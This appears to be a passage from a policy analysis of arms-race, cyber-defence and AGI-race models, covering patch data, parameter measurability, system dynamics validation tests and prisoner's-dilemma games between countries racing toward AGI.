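In this row, fielding time p and half-life h are both six months. Half-life always ranks first because it appears in the formula twice. Fielding time ranks above spending once p is more than about 1.4 times h. A state that needs a year to field a defence with a six-month half-life would gain more from cutting the fielding time by 10 per cent than from spending 10 per cent more.

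### Evidence from software repairs

Data on software flaws allow a partial check on the last ranking. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) fitted curves to past records of how long people took to write patches, install them and write exploits (programs that attack a flaw). About 78 per cent of flaws already had a patch when they became public. Patches for the rest usually followed quickly, but half of the affected systems took about 100 days to install a typical patch.

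The table applies the equations to flaws that became public before a patch existed. A system counts as exposed if an exploit exists and the system has no patch.

| Change | Systems exposed after 100 days |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Patches written instantly | 31% |
| Exploits written instantly | 60% |
| Both written instantly | 50% |
| Patches installed five times as fast | 10% |

Installing patches faster has by far the largest effect, although the comparison is uneven because it sets a fivefold speedup in installation against instant patch writing. CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn and Jackson worked, reports the decrease from faster installation as "400 percent", which is impossible. The equations imply that exposure falls to about a quarter of its original level.

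The records are several years old, and AI has since sped up the search for flaws. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, installation remains difficult for hospitals and public utilities, where it disrupts services. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards in June 2026 to act within months instead of years. If exploits now appear almost at once, the lower rows of the table better reflect current conditions, and the case for faster installation is stronger.

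Bono adds a parameter that none of these equations includes: how much a sign of attack on one system helps to detect attacks on others. If defenders share this information fully, an attacker gains no advantage from having more systems to attack, but if they share none, each system's protection shrinks towards zero as the number of systems grows. A single organisation can share information only among its own systems, so a government may have more influence by organising sharing between organisations than by subsidising defences.

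### What governments can change and what they can measure

| Parameter | Can a government move it? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reactivity (k) | Its own, yes; a rival's, mainly by agreement | Poor: arms data often reveal only the difference k − a |
| Restraint (a) | Partly, through budget limits | Poor, for the same reason |
| Closing rate (d) | Partly, through export controls and security | Fair: estimated lags of 4 to 14 months for Chinese models |
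| Adoption lag (1/s) | Its own, yes | Poor: two contrasting American cases |
| Decision time (T) | Partly, by making its forces harder to destroy | Good for missile flight times, weaker for cyberattacks |
| Checking rate (c) | Yes, with sensors, software and training | Very poor |
| Escalation factor (m) | Its own, yes; a rival's, hardly | Very poor: games and language models |
| Fielding time (p) | Yes | Fair for software patches and some weapons |
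| Countermeasure half-life (h) | Hardly, because the adversary largely sets it | Poor: a rough estimate of eight months from Ukraine |

The parameters that rank highest for arms, war and protection are all poorly measured. Some would be hard to measure better, because a state learns the half-life of its defences mainly by fighting, and no safe experiment can measure how a rival's leaders would respond to an attack.

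The adoption lag is an exception. A defence ministry could estimate its own lag from procurement records by comparing when a capability became available with when a working unit had it. In the illustration of who leads, this would remove a quarter to a half of the uncertainty, depending on how much the ministry knows about its rival.

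## How far the models can be trusted

Most of the parameters with the largest effect on the results are poorly measured, so confidence in a model has to rest partly on other grounds. In 1980 Jay Forrester and Peter Senge published 17 tests of a system dynamics model's structure, its behaviour and the policy advice that follows from it. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argues that no test can show a model to be true. A model can only be good enough for a purpose, and modellers build confidence in it by running many tests.

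Zagonel and Corbet, in *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, sort the tests a model has to pass by its purpose. A causal diagram only has to agree with what experts know about the system, while a forecasting model also has to predict something correctly.

### The standard tests

To test a model's structure, experts compare its links and decision rules with what they know about the real system. The units test is more mechanical and checks that both sides of every equation have the same units. In Richardson's equations, a reactivity per year times a number of weapons gives weapons per year, as required. The growth equation for frontier capability, dC/dt = g × C^φ, passes only if C is a ratio to its starting value. If C had physical units, the units of g would change with the value of φ.

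In an extreme-conditions test, the modeller feeds in very large or small values and checks that the results still make sense. If a contented state with a grievance of −5 has no weapons and no armed rival, then under Richardson's equation it would scrap five weapons a year that it doesn't have. Richardson could interpret negative arms as co-operation, but a modeller who counts drones has to stop the stock at zero. The barriers in Nagaraj and Lee's equations must also stop at zero, since negative barriers would let an attacker grow faster than it could with no barriers.

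Sterman calls a fit to past behaviour a necessary test but a weak one, because a modeller can always adjust a model until it matches the data. He recommends looking at the kind of error as well as its size. His example is a model of the American economy and its energy use that starts in 1950. Its typical error for private investment was 11.7 per cent, but nearly 90 per cent of the squared error came from year-to-year swings of the business cycle, which the model left out on purpose. The typical error for energy prices was similar, at 14 per cent, but more than half of that squared error was a constant bias, because the model missed part of the long fall in prices before 1970. A constant bias is more worrying because it suggests an error in the model's assumptions.

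The table applies these tests to three published models: Wilmes's model of a race in autonomous weapons, the resource diagram in *AI Sovereignty*, and the AI Safety Camp team's model of slowing AI down.

| Test | Weapons race | Resource diagram | Slowing AI down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Experts reviewed it | Open to review as a diagram | Research had to support each causal story |
| Units | Checked repeatedly | Waits for equations | Passes by default, since every quantity runs from 0 to 1 |
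| Extreme conditions | Tested, but defence spending passes 46% of GDP in 29% of runs | Waits for equations | Many assumptions break down at AGI, by the team's own account |
| Fit to past behaviour | Impossible, because both nations are fictitious | Not yet tried | No comparison with data |
| Sensitivity | 5,000 runs | Waits for equations | Not done |

Wilmes did the most testing. She consulted one group of experts to build the model and another to check it, although both groups came from the Dutch defence world, and she put the equations online. She also compared the conditions for races in the model with those in the research literature and found them similar. This is a looser check than fitting the model to data, because many different models could pass it.

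None of the three models has matched a real arms race. The units test is also weakest where it is most needed, in the AI Safety Camp team's model. That model puts public anger, lobbying and AI capability on the same scale, so the test can't catch mistakes in how it combines them.

Zagonel and Corbet write that modellers normally expect a system with many feedback loops to rarely change its pattern of behaviour when parameters vary within reasonable ranges. They also cite researchers who found that sensitivity analysis gave little benefit for the effort it took, though the researchers' measures were partly subjective. Arms race models are an exception, because a modest rise in reactivity can make an arms build-up grow endlessly instead of levelling off, so a modeller who skips the analysis may miss the main result.

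### Precise numbers for vague things

Critics object that precise numbers make guesses look like knowledge. A reactivity of 0.20 looks like a measurement even if the modeller made it up. System dynamics modellers also disagree about this. Zagonel and Corbet quote Coyle's warning that the risks of quantifying several poorly understood relationships are likely to outweigh any benefit, and Homer and Oliva's reply that simulation nearly always adds value.

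The AI Safety Camp team reported that it became less certain when it had to state its assumptions precisely enough to calculate with. It grew uncomfortable with assumptions that nobody had questioned, and its difficulty writing some equations showed where it needed more research.

Decisions can also depend on how large the effects are, which a diagram doesn't show. Kott and Skarin (2016), in *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency*, cite the debate over sending more American troops to Iraq in 2007. They think both sides would have agreed that extra troops could improve security, anger Iraqis and make the Iraqi government complacent. The two sides disagreed about how large each effect was. Most senior military leaders expected the harm to outweigh the benefit, but President Bush sent the troops. Violence fell sharply in 2008, and people still disagree about whether the troops were the cause.

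The team's reply is convincing for people who build a model, but much less so for those who only read its results. For example, the NATO paper's abstract overstated how often Wilmes's runs ended in races, and readers could spot the error only because she had published the underlying figures.

### Too few races to learn from

Nobody has observed a complete arms race in military AI, and few arms races of any kind are well documented. Modellers of insurgency have more cases to study, but Kott and Skarin's review describes how they too have coped with thin data. One team modelled the finances of an Algerian Islamist group and took the cost of an operation from a newspaper's quotation of an unnamed member of Hezbollah, a separate organisation in another country. Another modeller used studies of crime because they had no suitable data on insurgents.

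Anderson's 2007 model of the Anglo-Irish War is one of the better cases. In its main reinforcing loop, British coercion angers the Irish population, so the insurgents gain recruits and attack more, which leads to more coercion. In another loop, the attacks tire the British public, which presses for withdrawal. The model roughly reproduced the course of the war, but Anderson didn't explain where the parameter values came from, and Kott and Skarin presume that he chose them to match the same war. If so, the match shows that the loops could have produced the war, but not that the model would work for another one.

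A better test is to fit a model to some of the data and predict the rest. Richardson's figures for 1909 to 1913 are enough for a small test of this kind. A line fitted only to the increases up to 1912 predicts total budgets of £290 million for 1913, and the true figure was £289 million. But the same line predicts that budgets would grow more than tenfold over the next five years. War broke out in 1914, so we can't know when peacetime spending would have levelled off.

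Kott and Skarin describe a longer test, a simulation of political opinion in Northern Ireland that started from 1968 data and ran from 1969 to 2005. It represented the population as about 5,000 groups of people who influenced one another. The simulation reproduced the rise of the republican party Sinn Féin after 1981, but it overestimated support for moderate parties and stopped changing after 1994. Kott and Skarin find the result encouraging for such a simple model. However, the modellers fed in the actual dates of sectarian killings, which nobody could have known in 1969, so the run was not a true forecast.

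Sterman deals with the shortage of cases by estimating each parameter from evidence about its own part of the system, such as interviews or engineering data, instead of from the behaviour of the whole system. This works for the time an army takes to field a drone, which can be found in procurement records, but it works poorly for a government's reactivity because the only direct evidence is how that government has responded to rivals in the past.

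### The choice of loops

A modeller's choice of which feedback loops to include may determine the model's results. This was the main issue in the dispute over *The Limits to Growth*, whose standard run shows population and industry growing and then collapsing before 2100. The economist William Nordhaus had criticised the method of Forrester's *World Dynamics*, the model on which the study built, as "measurement without data". He found that different assumptions about population, technology or the substitution of one resource for another changed the model's behaviour dramatically.

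In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington found that world data had followed several of the study's scenarios fairly closely, including one that ends in collapse and one in which technology largely prevents it. The scenarios had hardly diverged by 2020, so half a century of data was not enough to tell which one the world was in.

The same problem arises with arms races. Suppose two identical states have 100 weapons each and have been growing their forces by 10 per cent a year. One modeller explains this growth by each state's reaction to the other's weapons, with a reactivity of 0.35 and a restraint of 0.25. Another explains it by a domestic arms industry that expands by 10 per cent a year whatever the rival does. Both models fit the past perfectly. But if one state then freezes its arms at 100, the other has 137 weapons after ten years in the first model and 272 in the second. A government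 deciding whether to offer a freeze would get opposite advice from the two models.

Modelers usually respond to a disputed loop by applying Mass and Senge's test to it. Choucri and colleagues cited published research for every link in their model of insurgency, which Kott and Skarin describe. Neither practice finds loops that nobody has thought of, but comparing the results with those of a different method helps.

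### Two games about the race to AGI

Game theory starts from what each side wants instead of from rules about how it reacts. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the extra risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

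A country gains from being the only one to accelerate if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30 per cent, the left side is 16. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high cost.

| Cost (c) | Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 25 | Baseline | 60 | 19 |
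| 25 | Accelerate | 51 | 35 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 instead of the 60 they would get if neither did, which is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 25, neither wants to accelerate first, but each would follow if the other did. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to accelerate and also for neither to, meaning that in either case neither country gains by changing its choice alone. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, in which each country mainly needs to be confident that the other won't accelerate.

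Acceleration remains an equilibrium however large c is, because one reckless country is assumed to cause the whole risk. Once its rival has accelerated, the cautious country bears c anyway. If each accelerating country instead added its own 25 of risk, neither would accelerate, whatever the other did. Abraham and colleagues list the original assumption among those that further work could change.

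They also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. If c is 10, each country commits to one pace throughout, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, mutual caution is stable when each country earns at least 0.67 more a year from it than from accelerating alone. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, each must earn at least 6 more. Mutual caution is therefore harder to sustain when both countries believe AGI is close. If the countries can respond to each other's past choices, each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. This threat can keep both cautious if they earn more from mutual caution than from a race before AGI arrives, and if each can detect what the other is doing.

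Root's series of games also starts with a prisoner's dilemma, but this one is about sabotage. The US and Chinese economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, each of which makes the competition less stable. Cooperation may become possible only once the game includes AI's own risks, which accumulate over time.

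Repeated play can support restraint in the game by Abraham and colleagues but increases competition in Root's game. Its effect depends on what the countries earn between rounds and how they can punish each other, so neither result applies to all repeated games.

The sabotage result also depends on how much sabotage costs the country that carries it out. Suppose both economies grow by 3 per cent if neither country sabotages the other and by 1 per cent if both do. If only one does, it grows by 4 per cent and its victim doesn't grow at all. Each country then grows faster by sabotaging, whatever its rival does. If retaliation lowers each saboteur's growth by another two percentage points, each country grows faster by not sabotaging. Mazarr, who doubts that threats of sabotage are credible, expects the costs to be far higher.

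### Do the two methods find the same drivers?

Both kinds of model have a threshold at which the outcome changes. In Richardson's equations, it changes when reactivity exceeds restraint, and in the game, when the gain from accelerating exceeds the loss it brings. But the main driver in the game is the first-mover advantage, A − B, which the feedback models leave out. In Wilmes's simulation, nations react to each other in the same way whether winning would bring them a small gain or lasting dominance. Danger to both sides also does not restrain anyone in her simulation, whereas it is the main reason to cooperate in both game studies.

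The game in turn leaves out much of what the feedback models contain. Its countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, so they never overestimate each other as Kreutzer's do. A country's chance of being first depends only on the pace each chooses, not on how far ahead it already is. The game has no delays, and B covers everything a follower gains by copying.

Combining the two methods can produce conclusions that neither produces alone. Suppose the first-mover advantage is proportional to the diffusion lag. In the example with a cost of 25, export controls that doubled the lag would raise A − B from 80 to 160 and the gain from accelerating from 16 to 32. Each country would then accelerate whatever the other did. Controls that protect a lead could therefore also make a race harder to stop. This also depends on c, which might fall if the controls kept dangerous capabilities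 away from reckless users.

The comparison gives some independent support to one finding, that perceptions matter. In Kreutzer's model, bias about a rival's arms can start a race, and in the game, the outcome depends on how large the countries believe the advantage and the danger to be. Karl Mueller, writing without equations in Perry World House's collection, similarly argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever its true abilities.

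The game is no better tested than the feedback models, and its parameters are at least as hard to measure. Comparing A − B with c requires putting the value of leading the world in AI and the harm of a catastrophe on one scale. The game's remedy is also uncertain because it relies on each country checking that the other is keeping its promise. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that traditional arms control suits AI badly. Military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to military and economic secrets.

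### Prediction, comparison and measurement

Forecasting exact values is the least supported use of these models. According to Sterman, Forrester showed that even a perfect model cannot predict the exact path of a social system for more than a quarter of its natural cycle, because chance events push the real path away from the simulated one. In the illustration of an arms race with delayed restraint, the lead alternated between the two states in a cycle of about 14 years, so even a perfect model could forecast who would be ahead for only about three and a half years. Kott and Skarin write that few people would claim reliable predictions from system dynamics models of insurgency.

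The models are more trustworthy for comparing policies, because an error that affects all policies equally doesn't change their order. Wilmes's runs are fairly good evidence that an early cap on autonomy prevents more races than a late one, since all her versions of the cap share the same assumptions, including that both nations obey. Her runs are much weaker evidence that obstructing a rival works better than a cap, because she assumes only of obstruction that it always succeeds and costs nothing.

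Models are most useful for finding what to measure, because even a wrong model can help with that. For example, people have long claimed that war-weariness at home encourages the enemy, and Iyengar and Monten tried to measure this effect in Iraq. They compared areas with more and less access to news about American opinion, and found that attacks increased just after American media reported a rise in anti-war feeling.

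In the games, with a first-mover advantage of 80 and a cost of 25, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if the cautious country has less than about a 19 per cent chance of being first, and a coordination game if its chance is higher. A government could ask its officials separately to estimate that chance, at almost no cost. Trying to reassure the rival would make sense if most answered 30 per cent, but reassurance alone would not be enough if most answered 10 per cent.
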